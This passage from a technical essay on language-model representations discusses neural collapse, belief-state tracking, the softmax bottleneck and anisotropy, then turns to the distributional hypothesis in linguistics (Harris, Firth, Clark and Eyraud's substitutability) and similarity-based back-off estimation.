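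The two ideal tables overlap because contexts with the same next word also share all their attributes. In the colour and shape language, with all eight next words equally common, the correlation between the tables is 0.71, so even a fully collapsed model would score 0.71 on the semantic table. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of contexts with different next words.

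In all three languages, the semantic correlation rose early in training and later fell, while the correlation with the label table increased. Pairs with different next words showed the same rise and fall. In the colour and shape language, some models reached a semantic correlation close to 1. The largest model, with eight layers and 64 components, clearly grouped contexts by colour and shape after 30 passes through the data. After 10,000 passes, it had moved close to the collapsed pattern.

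Larger models showed both phases more strongly, so a shortage of components can't explain the early phase. This differs from the three-phrase example, where the model generalised because it was too narrow to represent the smaller component. In the second and third languages, width mattered more than depth.

Collapse was less complete in these two languages. In the second, contexts with different next words still had some similarity at the end of training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the unequal frequencies. In the third, the semantic phase came later, and the categories were still faintly visible at epoch 10,000. Models with 8 or 16 components kept most of their semantic structure, while those with 64 or 128 developed more at their peak and then lost more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree structure is harder to learn and may favour the coarser grouping, especially in narrow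 models.

The label pattern was generally strongest in a model's last layers, which are closest to the prediction. In the colour and shape language, earlier and middle layers could keep the semantic grouping while the last layer lost it. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed strong signs of both patterns, so the layers don't divide neatly into early semantic ones and late label-driven ones.

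### Why shared words produce the early phase

Zhao and colleagues reproduce the two phases in a much simpler model, the spherical bag-of-words model. It computes the context vector by adding up the input embeddings of the words in a context and rescaling the sum to length 1. An ordinary softmax layer then makes the prediction. The model has no attention, and word order has no effect. For the proofs, they fix the output vectors at the equally spaced positions of neural collapse and train only the input embeddings.

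Their first theorem describes one step of gradient descent. It assumes that the model starts with nearly uniform predictions, that the sums have nearly equal lengths before rescaling, and that no context vector already points towards its correct output vector. In a simplified version of the colour and shape language, there is one word for each colour and shape, and each next word has m contexts. The identification number of a red circle occurs in one context, so its embedding moves only towards the output vector of "red_circle". The word "red" occurs in the contexts of four next words, so its embedding moves towards the output vectors of all four. The embedding of "circle" moves towards the output vectors of "red_circle" and "blue_circle".

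Adding these movements together gives the movement of the whole context. Up to a constant and a small error, the sum for a context with next word k moves by

w_k + m Σ_l s_kl w_l

where w_l is the output vector of the next word l, and s_kl is the number of attributes that k and l share. The identification number contributes the first term, and the shared words contribute the second, which in this language is 2m times as long. With five contexts for each next word, as in the paper's simulation, the formula gives these cosines between movements:

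| Pair of contexts | First step | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and red square | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue circle | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue square | −0.70 | −0.14 |

Words recur across contexts even though no whole context occurs twice. The output vectors are all equally far apart, so the similarity between the red circle and the red square comes entirely from the word "red" in both contexts.

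The same calculation places a context the model has never seen. If a red circle has a new identification number whose embedding is close to zero, then after the first step "red" and "circle" alone move its vector in almost the same direction as the vectors of the red circles in the training data, with a cosine of 0.998.

The second theorem covers the end of training. If gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss, all contexts with the same next word have the same vector, and the cosine between vectors from any two groups is −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of possible next words. For eight next words, this is −0.14. Zhao and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that training reaches this loss. The result also requires rescaling the context vectors to length 1. Without rescaling, they keep their semantic structure even at the end of training. In simulations, the model passed through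 both phases whether or not the output vectors were trainable.

The second theorem covers only training contexts, and its conclusion may not hold for new ones. Eight equally spaced vectors need seven dimensions, but the eight sums of a colour embedding and a shape embedding span at most five. In this model, collapse is therefore possible only if the identification numbers supply the other dimensions, and a new context doesn't have those numbers. The proof uses a solution in which the embeddings of "red" and "circle" are zero and the context vectors depend only on the identification numbers. That solution fits the training data perfectly but can't place a new red circle. A transformer can combine "red" and "circle" in more complex ways than addition, so its context vectors could collapse without relying on the identification numbers.

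Zhao and colleagues measured only the vectors of training contexts, not predictions for new contexts. They leave the link between the early phase and generalisation to future work. They caution that their models went through the same data up to 10,000 times, whereas language models usually train on mostly fresh text. They expect a single pass to change both the theory and the results. It is not known when a model trained this way would be in the early phase.

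Some contexts do recur in real training. A language model predicts the fourth word of a document from the first three, and those three words may occur many times in the corpus with different continuations. Such short contexts could give the model its first information about which words are alike, but they are a tiny fraction of all the contexts in a long document, and Zhao and colleagues don't know whether they are enough to matter.

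## Contexts that share a next word but must be kept apart

The explanation so far treats contexts as alike if the same words follow them. But a model must distinguish some of these contexts, and whether two vectors are close depends on the distance measure.

### The word after next

Take a text that starts with "left" and repeats "left and right and" without end. The process behind it has four states:

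| State | Next word | Then moves to |
|---|---|---|
| A | left | B |
| B | and | C |
| C | right | D |
| D | and | A |

The words "left" and "right" are both always followed by "and". The two contexts therefore have identical next-word distributions, but the word after "and" is "right" in the first case and "left" in the second.

A recurrent network keeps a single vector and updates it after every word. If its vectors after "left" and "right" were equal, they would still be equal after it had read "and". It could then do no better than give "left" and "right" a probability of 1/2 each, for a loss of 0.69 on every second word. To avoid this loss, the vectors after "left" and "right" must differ, even though predicting "and" doesn't require it. If the network predicts directly from this vector and the spanning condition holds, the two predictions can't be exactly equal, but they can differ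 only in the log-odds of words that are very improbable after both contexts.

Automata theory, the study of abstract machines that read strings, has a stricter notion of similarity that covers this case. Two contexts x and y are Nerode-equivalent if they have the same set of complete continuations, meaning that for every string z, the text xz is allowed exactly when yz is. The contexts that occur in the example fall into four classes, one for each state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses this idea to test whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states.

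Two contexts are Nerode equivalent if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. For a language model, the natural counterpart is that every continuation, of any length, has the same probability after both contexts.

### Belief states in transformers

A reader often can't tell which state a process is in. Someone who joins the example text in the middle and sees only "and" should give states C and A a probability of 1/2 each. Such a distribution over hidden states is a belief state. If η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after the word x it becomes

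η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

where the entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j. The belief state determines the probability of every continuation, not just of the next word.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether transformers trained only on next-token prediction keep track of belief states. One of the processes it uses produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is, but the third depends on both. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

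Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the trained transformer's internal vectors to the correct belief states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the mapped vectors, while distances between next-token distributions accounted for only 31 percent. Because they fitted the map to the belief states, this shows that a linear map can recover the distinctions between those states, but not that the raw vectors are arranged in the same way.

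The fit worked only when they joined the vectors from all layers, because the last layer represented the belief states poorly. This makes sense for a transformer, since later positions use only the earlier layers of previous positions, and only the output layer uses the final context vector. That vector can therefore merge contexts that have the same next-word distribution while the earlier layers keep them apart. In another of their processes, where different belief states give different next-token predictions, the belief geometry appeared in the last layer. Cho's claim about context vectors can therefore hold in a transformer that also keeps the information it will need later.

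These processes had three to five states and two or three tokens. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used data from five independent processes running in parallel, with a vocabulary of 433 tokens. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the transformer's vectors fell to about 10. When the processes were not quite independent, the transformers still tended to track them separately early in training, although this made their predictions worse.

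*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. A teacher model generated text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states, and a student model learned from that text alone. A linear map could recover the correct belief state from the student's vectors, though the recovered state was noisier than an ideal observer's.

Nobody knows the hidden states for real language, but we can compare contexts by how a model continues them. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of a model's logits, with a row for each of up to 10,000 text beginnings and columns for possible continuations. Two beginnings with identical rows would be interchangeable for all the continuations in the table. Across many models, a small number of components approximated these tables well, so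 the rows differ in far fewer ways than they could. They also show that the limited width of the output layer doesn't explain this.

### "One" is not quite like "four"

Shared followers can also mislead when only the next word matters. "One" and "four" both come before "hundred", "thousand", "million" and "more", but "teams" follows only "four" and "team" only "one". A model can agree on the shared followers and still separate the two contexts. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "hundred", (0.5, 1) for "teams", (0.5, −1) for "team" and (−1, 0) for "theorem", and the context vectors are (3, 2) for "four" and (3, −2) for "one". The probabilities are then

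| | hundred | teams | team | theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| one | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.001 |

The two context vectors are a distance of 4 apart, but "hundred" is equally probable after both contexts. The difference between the vectors is perpendicular to the output vector of "hundred" and changes only the probabilities of "team" and "teams".

A model learns this second direction only if its training corpus contains evidence for it. Replacing "three" with "one", "teams" with "hundred" and "groups" with "teams" turns Cho's corpus of "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups" into "one hundred", "four hundred" and "four teams". The calculations stay the same, so a model that has learned only the larger component, at the strength used earlier, gives "teams" a probability of 0.24 after "one", compared with 0.09 for an unrelated word. The same step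 that correctly predicts "three groups" from the first corpus wrongly predicts "one teams" from the second, and neither corpus contains evidence that would distinguish the two cases.

With the four words "hundred", "team", "teams" and "other", adding the phrase "one team" makes the shared component and the component that separates "one" from "four" equally large. If they start out equally strong, they develop together, and "teams" never becomes more likely than "other" after "one".

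The more followers two contexts share, the later a model learns to separate them. Suppose "one" and "four" are both followed by "hundred", "thousand", "million" and "more", but only "one" is followed by "team" and only "four" by "teams". If each phrase occurs once and the vocabulary is large, the shared component has a singular value of 3 and the separating component has a singular value of 1, so the shared component at first grows three times as fast. A model that has learned only the shared component gives "team" and "teams" the same score after "one", half the score of "hundred".

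A small corpus also makes it hard to tell a word that cannot come next from one that is missing by chance. If "teams" makes up 1 percent of the words after "three", there is a 37 percent chance that 100 occurrences of "three" include no "three teams". With 500 occurrences, the chance is below 1 percent.

Contexts with many possible next words are especially hard to learn. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) analyse a context with k equally likely next words in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. Early in training, the fit improves at a rate proportional to 1/k because each word occurs less often. Each training example also shows only one of the k words, which scatters their logits around the correct values. If training continues with a fixed step size, this scatter leaves an error proportional to (k − 1)/k, which is zero when k = 1.

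### What a narrow model can't represent

Even unlimited data would not let every model represent every set of next-word distributions. The matrix of logits, L, is the product of a V × d matrix of output vectors and a d × N matrix of context vectors, where N is the number of contexts. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are linearly independent, and the rank of a product can't exceed that of either factor, so

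rank(L) ≤ d

The softmax subtracts log Z(c) from every logit in the column for c:

log P(w | c) = L[w, c] − log Z(c)

The subtracted matrix has identical rows, so its rank is 1, and subtracting it raises the rank by at most 1. The matrix of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1, or d + 2 if the model also has biases. If the true matrix has a higher rank, no encoder can make the model's predictions right after every context. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*.

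Suppose three contexts each give a different one of three words a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The matrix of log-probabilities has rank 3, so one component is not enough without biases. With one component, each word's output vector is a single number. A positive context vector favours the word with the largest number and a negative one favours the word with the smallest, so the middle word can never be the most probable. With two components, the output vectors can form a triangle, and each word can be the most probable in its own context.

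Yang and colleagues suspected that the true matrix for a natural language has a very high rank, perhaps close to the vocabulary size of around 100,000, while the context vectors in models at the time had a few hundred components. They therefore computed several softmax distributions from different context vectors and averaged the probabilities. The logarithm of this average is not a linear function of the vectors, so the rank limit no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, this lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. They also warned against removing the limit just by widening the softmax layer, because a much wider layer tends to overfit, as n-gram tables do.

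Later work suggests that the limit matters less for the words a model is likely to choose. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that two components are enough to bring the probability of the most likely word after each context arbitrarily close to its correct value. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even random output vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. Zucchet and colleagues prove that 2k components are enough to represent any set of distributions that each have k equally likely next words, if the encoder can place its context vectors freely. Under that condition, GPT-2 Small's 768 components could therefore handle up to 384 equally likely next words.

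Researchers currently disagree about whether the narrow output layer harms training. The loss produces one error signal for each of the V logits, but these reach the context vector as only d numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation* found that 95 to 99 percent of the signal's norm is lost on the way. The paper also compared models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. A model with rank 4,096 matched the final loss of a model with rank 32 after about a sixteenth of the training text.

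Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that lowering the rank also changes which predictions the model can make. To separate these effects, Murugan left the possible predictions unchanged and reduced only the rank of the signal sent back to the context vector. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving that rank raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the whole output layer raised it by 0.18. The part of the signal that doesn't reach the context vector still adjusts the output vectors. These models were almost a thousand times smaller than those in *Lost in Backpropagation*, so the size of the effect in large models is still an open question.

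### Directions the output layer barely reads

As the bound with σ_min showed, a context vector can move far in a direction along which the output vectors hardly differ without changing the logits much. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) sorted directions by the singular values of the output-vector matrix and called those with small singular values "dark".

A transformer can use these directions to carry information that it doesn't need for the next prediction. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values. In four middle layers of Qwen3-8B, they shuffled the corresponding parts of the internal vectors between positions in a text. In one test, where a passage contained a planted fact that contradicted what the model had learned in training, the share of cases in which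 the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88 to 22 percent. Accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by at most 2 percentage points. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, where the share fell from 83 to 65 percent.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found that dark directions affect predictions even in the last layer, where no later layer can use the information they carry. In ten models, changing the final vector along these directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

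A distance between logits counts all words equally, while the prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. After "She poured the milk into the", suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 1/2. Raising one logit by a small ε and lowering the other by ε changes the KL divergence by about ε²/2. The same change to two very improbable words would barely affect it. Xu found that the leading candidates often differ along the directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies least. The results varied a lot between texts, however, and changes along these directions had the larger effect on the prediction in only 47 to 68 percent of them, depending on the model.

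### When every vector points the same way

Cosine similarity ignores length, but a component shared by all contexts can make different contexts look similar. The context vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. If all contexts have a first component of 3, that component adds the same amount to a given word's logit everywhere, just as a bias does, so it doesn't distinguish one context from another. Without it, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1.

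Researchers call vectors anisotropic when they lie in a narrow cone like this. One sign is a high average cosine between randomly chosen pairs. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives values of around 0.99 for averaged vectors from the language model BERT and 0.9999 for the internal states of a small Mamba model. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A result near 1 means one shared direction dominates. For the two vectors above, the ratio is 3/√10, or about 0.95.

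A common remedy, which *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) uses, is to subtract the average vector before taking cosines. That may not be enough if a few other directions also dominate. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found a layer in several model families, including Qwen3, where two dimensions accounted for 98 percent of the variation. The cause of anisotropy is still debated. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) lists the training objective, the attention mechanism and the syntax of language as possible causes.

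### Different prompts, different vectors

Even if contexts with the same followers move together, they almost never end up with the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a standard transformer starts with random weights and trains for a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one any two different prompts have different final vectors.

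The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. The parts of a standard transformer are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient steps don't move them into it.

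The theorem rules out equal vectors but sets no minimum distance, so two vectors can still be close. If the vectors of two contexts are 0.001 apart and the longest output vector has length 2, then by the earlier bound the log-probability of any next word differs by at most 0.004 between the two contexts. The contexts remain distinct, but what the model learned about the next word after one still carries over to the other. The theorem is also compatible with neural collapse, in which vectors become equal only in the limit of endless training.

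Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with equal vectors. They counted vectors as equal only if they were less than 0.000001 apart, much closer than they need to be to give similar predictions. The smallest distance between two vectors in the last layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.79 for a small model trained on children's stories. These distances depend on the scale of each model's vectors, so they don't show how similar the predictions were. Among the closest prompts, they also found five pairs with very similar vectors, which they took as a sign of overlapping meaning.

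The remaining differences between the vectors are large enough to identify the text. Given the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, one algorithm works through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens at each until the computed vector matches the given one. In a test on 20-token prompts, it recovered every prompt exactly.

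## The distributional hypothesis in linguistics

Linguists developed the distributional hypothesis in the 1950s to describe human languages. It links the meanings of words to the contexts in which they occur. Cho's algebra is about contexts rather than words, so proving one does not prove the other.

### Harris and Firth

The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to describe a language by how its parts occur relative to one another, without appealing to history or meaning. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defines the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments. An environment is the other elements in an actual utterance and their positions. In "the cat is asleep", the environment of "cat" is "the" before it and "is asleep" after it. A language model's context, by contrast, contains only the preceding words.

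Harris relies on distribution even for questions that seem to be about meaning, such as whether "persist" and "person" each have one meaningful part or two. "Persist" has two because it belongs to a set of words, including "consist", "resist", "pertain" and "contain", that recombine the same parts. "Person" belongs to no such set, so it has one.

Harris begins his argument about meaning with the fact that not every adjective occurs with every noun. This is usually explained by speakers choosing adjectives that make sense with the noun. Harris agrees that meaning influences the choice, but adds that these choices leave a pattern linguists can measure. If two words differ more in meaning than another pair, their distributions will often differ more too, or as Harris puts it, "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

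As a collection of utterances grows, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same environments, except in sentences that mention both, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". Many environments where "oculist" appears do not suit "lawyer", such as "I've had my eyes examined by the same ... for twenty years". A linguist can test this by counting occurrences, or by asking native speakers to fill the gap with any words they like.

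Harris turns these comparisons into a scale. Words with almost identical environments are synonyms. Words that share only some environments have different meanings, and the more their environments differ, the more their meanings tend to differ. Words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes.

Harris did not think distributional analysis could fully define a word's meaning, and he held that the structures of form and meaning are similar in some respects but not identical. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the pair "oculist" and "eye-doctor", was more sceptical and thought nobody could show that differences in meaning correspond to differences in distribution.

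The best-known slogan for the hypothesis comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette observe that textbooks on language processing cite Harris and Firth together but seldom discuss how they differ. Reading both closely, they find two divergent theories of meaning. Harris stays within linguistic form, while Firth's "company" also includes the situation in which people use a word. A model trained only on text has access to that situation only as far as the text describes it.

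Computational linguists Alessandro Lenci and Magnus Sahlgren distinguish a weak and a strong reading of the hypothesis. On the weak reading, distribution and meaning are correlated, whatever the cause. For example, "oculist" may occur near "eyes" because oculists treat eyes. On the strong reading, the contexts in which people encounter a word help to shape its meaning in their minds. Harris's correlation requires only the weak reading. Distribution must shape the word vectors of a language model trained only on text, because the model has no other source of information about words, but this does not settle whether the vectors capture meaning.

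### The substitution test

Harris also describes how speakers form utterances they have never heard, by noticing partial similarities among the utterances they know and making new combinations along the same lines. For example, English had "analytic", "periodic" and "periodicity" before logicians began to use "analyticity". The new word completes the pattern, just as "three groups" completes that of "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups".

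The inference behind both is a substitution test: if two expressions share some environments, they probably share others. Clark and Eyraud (2007), in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, find an ambiguity in informal versions of this test. Suppose that u and v are two strings of words, and that l and r are the words before and after them. Two different conditions could make u and v count as similar:

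- Some environment suits both, so that l u r and l v r are both sentences for at least one choice of l and r.
- Every environment that suits one also suits the other.

A learner can observe that two strings share an environment, but it can safely swap them everywhere only if they share all their environments. Clark and Eyraud therefore define substitutable languages, in which any two strings that share one environment share them all. They prove that an algorithm can learn a substitutable language from correct sentences alone if the language is context-free, meaning that its grammar builds phrases from smaller phrases regardless of the surrounding words.

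The algorithm lists every string of words inside the sample sentences and links any two that share an environment. It treats linked strings as one category and writes grammar rules for combining the categories. Given Cho's three phrases, it links "three" with "four" because both precede "teams", and "teams" with "groups" because both follow "four". It then accepts "three groups". For the same reason, it would accept "one teams" after seeing "one hundred", "four hundred" and "four teams".

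Some very simple languages are not substitutable. If the only sentences are "a" and "aa", the algorithm treats the two as interchangeable because each can be a whole sentence, and it ends up accepting any number of a's. The language in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's is not substitutable either, but adding a "c" between the a's and the b's in every sentence makes it substitutable.

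English is not substitutable. Clark and Eyraud (2006), in *Learning Auxiliary Fronting with Grammatical Inference*, give the sentences "The rose died", "The cat died" and "The cat rose from its basket". "Rose" and "cat" share an environment in the first two, so the test would allow "The cat cat from its basket". This example fails because "rose" can be a noun or a verb. Clark and Eyraud consider pairs like "John is hungry" and "John is running" more serious, because the ambiguity is in the environment: "John is" can precede either an adjective or a verb form.

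The test can still produce correct sentences of a kind missing from the data. Clark and Eyraud trained the algorithm on six short sentences, including "the man died", "the man who is hungry died", "the man is hungry", "the man is ordering dinner" and "is the man hungry?". None was a question with a relative clause. The algorithm treated "the man" and "the man who is hungry" as interchangeable, and did the same with "hungry" and "ordering dinner". It therefore accepted "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" and rejected the incorrect "is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?". Some linguists had argued that children could not learn this distinction without innate knowledge, because they rarely hear such questions. But Clark and Eyraud concede that grammars learned from such tiny samples accept far too many other sentences, and that with more realistic data the algorithm would eventually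 accept the incorrect questions too.

The algorithm goes wrong because it merges two strings completely if they share even one environment. A better learner would also consider how many environments the strings share and how many they do not.

### When people extend a word to a new environment

People weigh this evidence, at least in a small artificial language. Reeder, Newport and Aslin, in *From shared contexts to syntactic categories*, played recordings of nonsense sentences such as "flairb tomber fluggit" to adult English speakers. Every sentence had a core of three words, one each from categories A, X and B, in that order. Each category had three words, so 27 cores were possible. Optional extra words at either end prevented listeners from identifying a category by its position in the sentence. The words had no meanings, and the categories did not differ systematically in sound.

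After listening, participants rated sentences from 1 (definitely not from the language) to 5 (definitely from it). Some sentences were familiar, some were correct but new, and some broke the word order, for example by putting an A-word after the X-word. The experiments varied how many combinations participants heard and whether every X-word occurred with every A-word and every B-word.

| Combinations heard | Neighbours of each X-word | Familiar | Correct but new | Ungrammatical |
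|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 27 | all A- and B-words | 3.78 | 3.69 | 2.58 |
| 9 of 27 | all A- and B-words | 3.54 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| 9 of 27 | two of three A- and B-words | 3.79 | 3.48 | 2.85 |
| 9 of 27, three times as often | two of three A- and B-words | 4.01 | 3.46 | 2.01 |

When the X-words shared all their neighbours, people rated new combinations about as highly as familiar ones, even after hearing only a third of the possible combinations. When the X-words shared only some neighbours, people rated new combinations significantly lower than familiar ones, and the difference was larger when they heard the same incomplete set three times as often. Reeder and colleagues conclude that people come to treat the repeated absence of a combination as a sign that it may not be allowed.

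The ratings can also be described differently. With longer exposure, the average rating of new combinations barely changed (3.48 to 3.46), while familiar sentences were rated higher and ungrammatical ones lower. New combinations were therefore rated 1.45 points above ungrammatical sentences, up from 0.63. In the three-phrase model, the corresponding lead of "groups" over "other" disappears when training is unlimited. The comparison is loose, since half an hour of listening is far from unlimited training and each experiment used different people.

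In further experiments, Reeder and colleagues tested a case closer to "three groups", where "three" has occurred with only one follower. They added a fourth X-word that people heard between only one A-word and one B-word. When the other three X-words shared all their neighbours and people heard many combinations, they rated the new word at 3.59 in its familiar environment, 3.28 in new ones and 2.61 in ungrammatical sentences. The difference between familiar and new environments was not statistically significant. When the other X-words shared only some neighbours and people had three times the exposure, the ratings were 4.06, 3.44 and 2.37, and the difference between familiar and new was significant. How readily people extended a word beyond a single environment therefore depended on how consistently the other words behaved as a category.

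The participants already knew English and had to learn only one category, whereas categories in a natural language overlap. Reeder and colleagues cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that a learner who only counts which words occur together could hear "Jim eats fish", "Jim eats quietly" and "Jim likes fish", and wrongly conclude that "Jim likes quietly" is possible. Pinker thought learners also need to use meaning to avoid such errors.

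### Similar contexts and similar words

The substitution test can be applied in two ways to a table of a language model's next-word probabilities, with a row for each word and a column for each context. Comparing columns shows which contexts have similar followers, and comparing rows shows which words follow similar contexts. Cho argues that contexts with similar followers have similar context vectors. The linguists' hypothesis more closely resembles the corresponding claim about words, that words which follow similar contexts have similar output vectors.

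The difference is hard to see in Cho's example because the contexts "three" and "four" are single words. If they share followers, they share the right-hand part of their distribution in Harris's sense. Longer contexts such as "The cat is walking in the" are not words, and two of them can have the same followers without meaning the same thing. Even for single words, the followers are only half of the environment. In the earlier example, "and" always followed both "left" and "right", although they are opposites.

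Training moves the context and output vectors together, so both kinds of similarity can support "three groups". But a proof about context vectors doesn't automatically apply to output vectors, because the softmax normalises over words, not contexts.

### What accurate prediction implies about words

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* proves a version of the claim about words for softmax models. For each word w, it considers P(c | w), the probability that the context was c given that the next word is w. It compares two words w and v by the Hellinger distance H between these distributions:

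H² = 1 − Σ_c √(P(c | w) P(c | v))

The distance is 0 if both words have the same distribution over contexts and 1 if they share no contexts at all.

The model learns to predict words from contexts, but Bayes' rule turns its predictions around. The probability of a context given a word is proportional to the probability of the word given the context, multiplied by how common the context is. With the softmax formula, this gives

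P(c | w) ∝ exp(u_w · h(c)) P(c) / Z(c)

The factor P(c)/Z(c) is the same for every word, so in the model, two words with the same output vector have the same distribution over contexts.

The converse needs a condition like the earlier spanning condition, with words and contexts swapped: the context vectors must vary in every direction in which output vectors differ. Let b² and B² be the lower and upper limits on this variation. Let D be the distance between the two output vectors, p the overall frequency of the rarer word, and ε the model's average KL divergence from the true next-word distributions. The theorem is

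√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + √(ε/p)

If the predictions are perfect and b and B are both 1, output vectors at distance 1 correspond to a Hellinger distance of 0.34, and those at distance 3 to 0.82. Words therefore have nearby output vectors when their contexts are similar and distant ones when their contexts are very different.

The term √(ε/p) limits what the theorem guarantees for rare words. If ε is 0.0001, the term is 0.1 for a word that makes up 1 percent of the text, and 1 for a word that makes up 0.01 percent. Since H always lies between 0 and 1, the bounds guarantee nothing for the rarer word. This happens because ε weights each word by its frequency, so a model can be badly wrong about a rare word's contexts with little effect on its average error.

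If "eye-doctor" is three times as common as "oculist" and they occur in exactly the same contexts, "eye-doctor" must be three times as probable after every context. A softmax without biases cannot do this if the two words have equal output vectors. The theorem's condition on variation excludes this case when the predictions are perfect. If each word has a bias, the biases can account for the difference in frequency while the output vectors stay equal.

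The theorem compares the true distributions of contexts, not the distributions in a particular corpus, where "cup" and "mug" may have no long context in common. It applies to a model that has already learned the true probabilities and does not explain how a model learns them from contexts that each show only one next word.

A simulation in the same paper used an artificial language with known true distances and 48 words in 16 groups of three. Words in the same group occurred in the same contexts but with different frequencies. The next word depended on the previous three, and each context allowed 18 plausible next words. A small transformer with 16-component vectors was trained on 500,000 examples without any information about the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the squared distance between average embeddings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the squared Hellinger distance.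 Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. The embeddings reflected the true similarities better when the model predicted more accurately.

This result is stronger than the theorem can explain. The prediction error levelled off at about 0.07 for the better of the two transformer designs. For a word of average frequency, 1/48, the term √(ε/p) is then about 1.9, so the bounds allow any Hellinger distance. The model also used the same vectors for input embeddings and output vectors, whereas the theorem concerns only their role in the output layer. The simulation shows that word vectors can recover similarities between contexts even when the prediction error is much too large for the theorem to guarantee it.

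### How far this is similarity of meaning

Cho uses "happy", "sad" and "angry" to show that words with similar distributions can differ in some aspects of meaning. All three can follow "I feel very", but they express different sentiments. A model given only short contexts like this one has little basis for separating them.

Longer contexts help distinguish "happy" from "sad", because "happy" is more likely after good news and "sad" after bad news. Suppose 80 percent of the occurrences of each word are in the same neutral contexts, in the same proportions, while the other 20 percent follow good news for "happy" and bad news for "sad". The squared Hellinger distance between the two words is then 0.2, compared with 1 for two words that share no contexts. The distributions reflect the difference in sentiment, but they are still mostly the same.

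This kind of similarity is useful for predicting unseen n-grams. A model that has learned from "I feel very happy today" should also give a sensible probability to "I feel very sad today". The same similarity can make it harder to decide whether a film review is favourable, because that task depends on the difference between the two words. Harris's scale allows for both cases, since words that share some environments but not others differ in meaning to a corresponding degree.

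A more basic objection is that form alone cannot supply meaning. On this view, knowing what "llama" means includes being able to connect the word with the animal, and no amount of text about llamas provides that connection. Harris partly agrees, observing that people can have ideas or feelings they cannot easily put into the language available to them.

Sahlgren (2008) replies in *The Distributional Hypothesis* that distributional representations fully account for linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. The reply depends on limiting "linguistic meaning" to what the use of words within language can show. Someone who thinks that the meaning of "llama" includes its link to actual llamas will reject that limit. The disagreement does not affect the prediction of "chases a llama", which requires only the information that "llama" occurs in many of the same contexts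 as "cat" and "dog".

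## Counting methods built on the same idea

A program can discover that "llama" occurs in many of the same contexts as "cat" by comparing counts, without learning any vectors. In 1992 Essen and Steinbiss used such comparisons to estimate the probabilities of unseen word pairs. Dagan, Pereira and Lee built the idea into a back-off model in *Similarity-Based Estimation of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* (1994). Their method carries out Cho's inference from "four groups" to "three groups" in explicit steps.

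### Borrowing predictions from similar words

The first step sets aside some probability for followers that never occurred. Back-off models commonly do this with the Good–Turing formula, which replaces a bigram's count r with a smaller number:

r* = (r + 1) n_{r+1} / n_r

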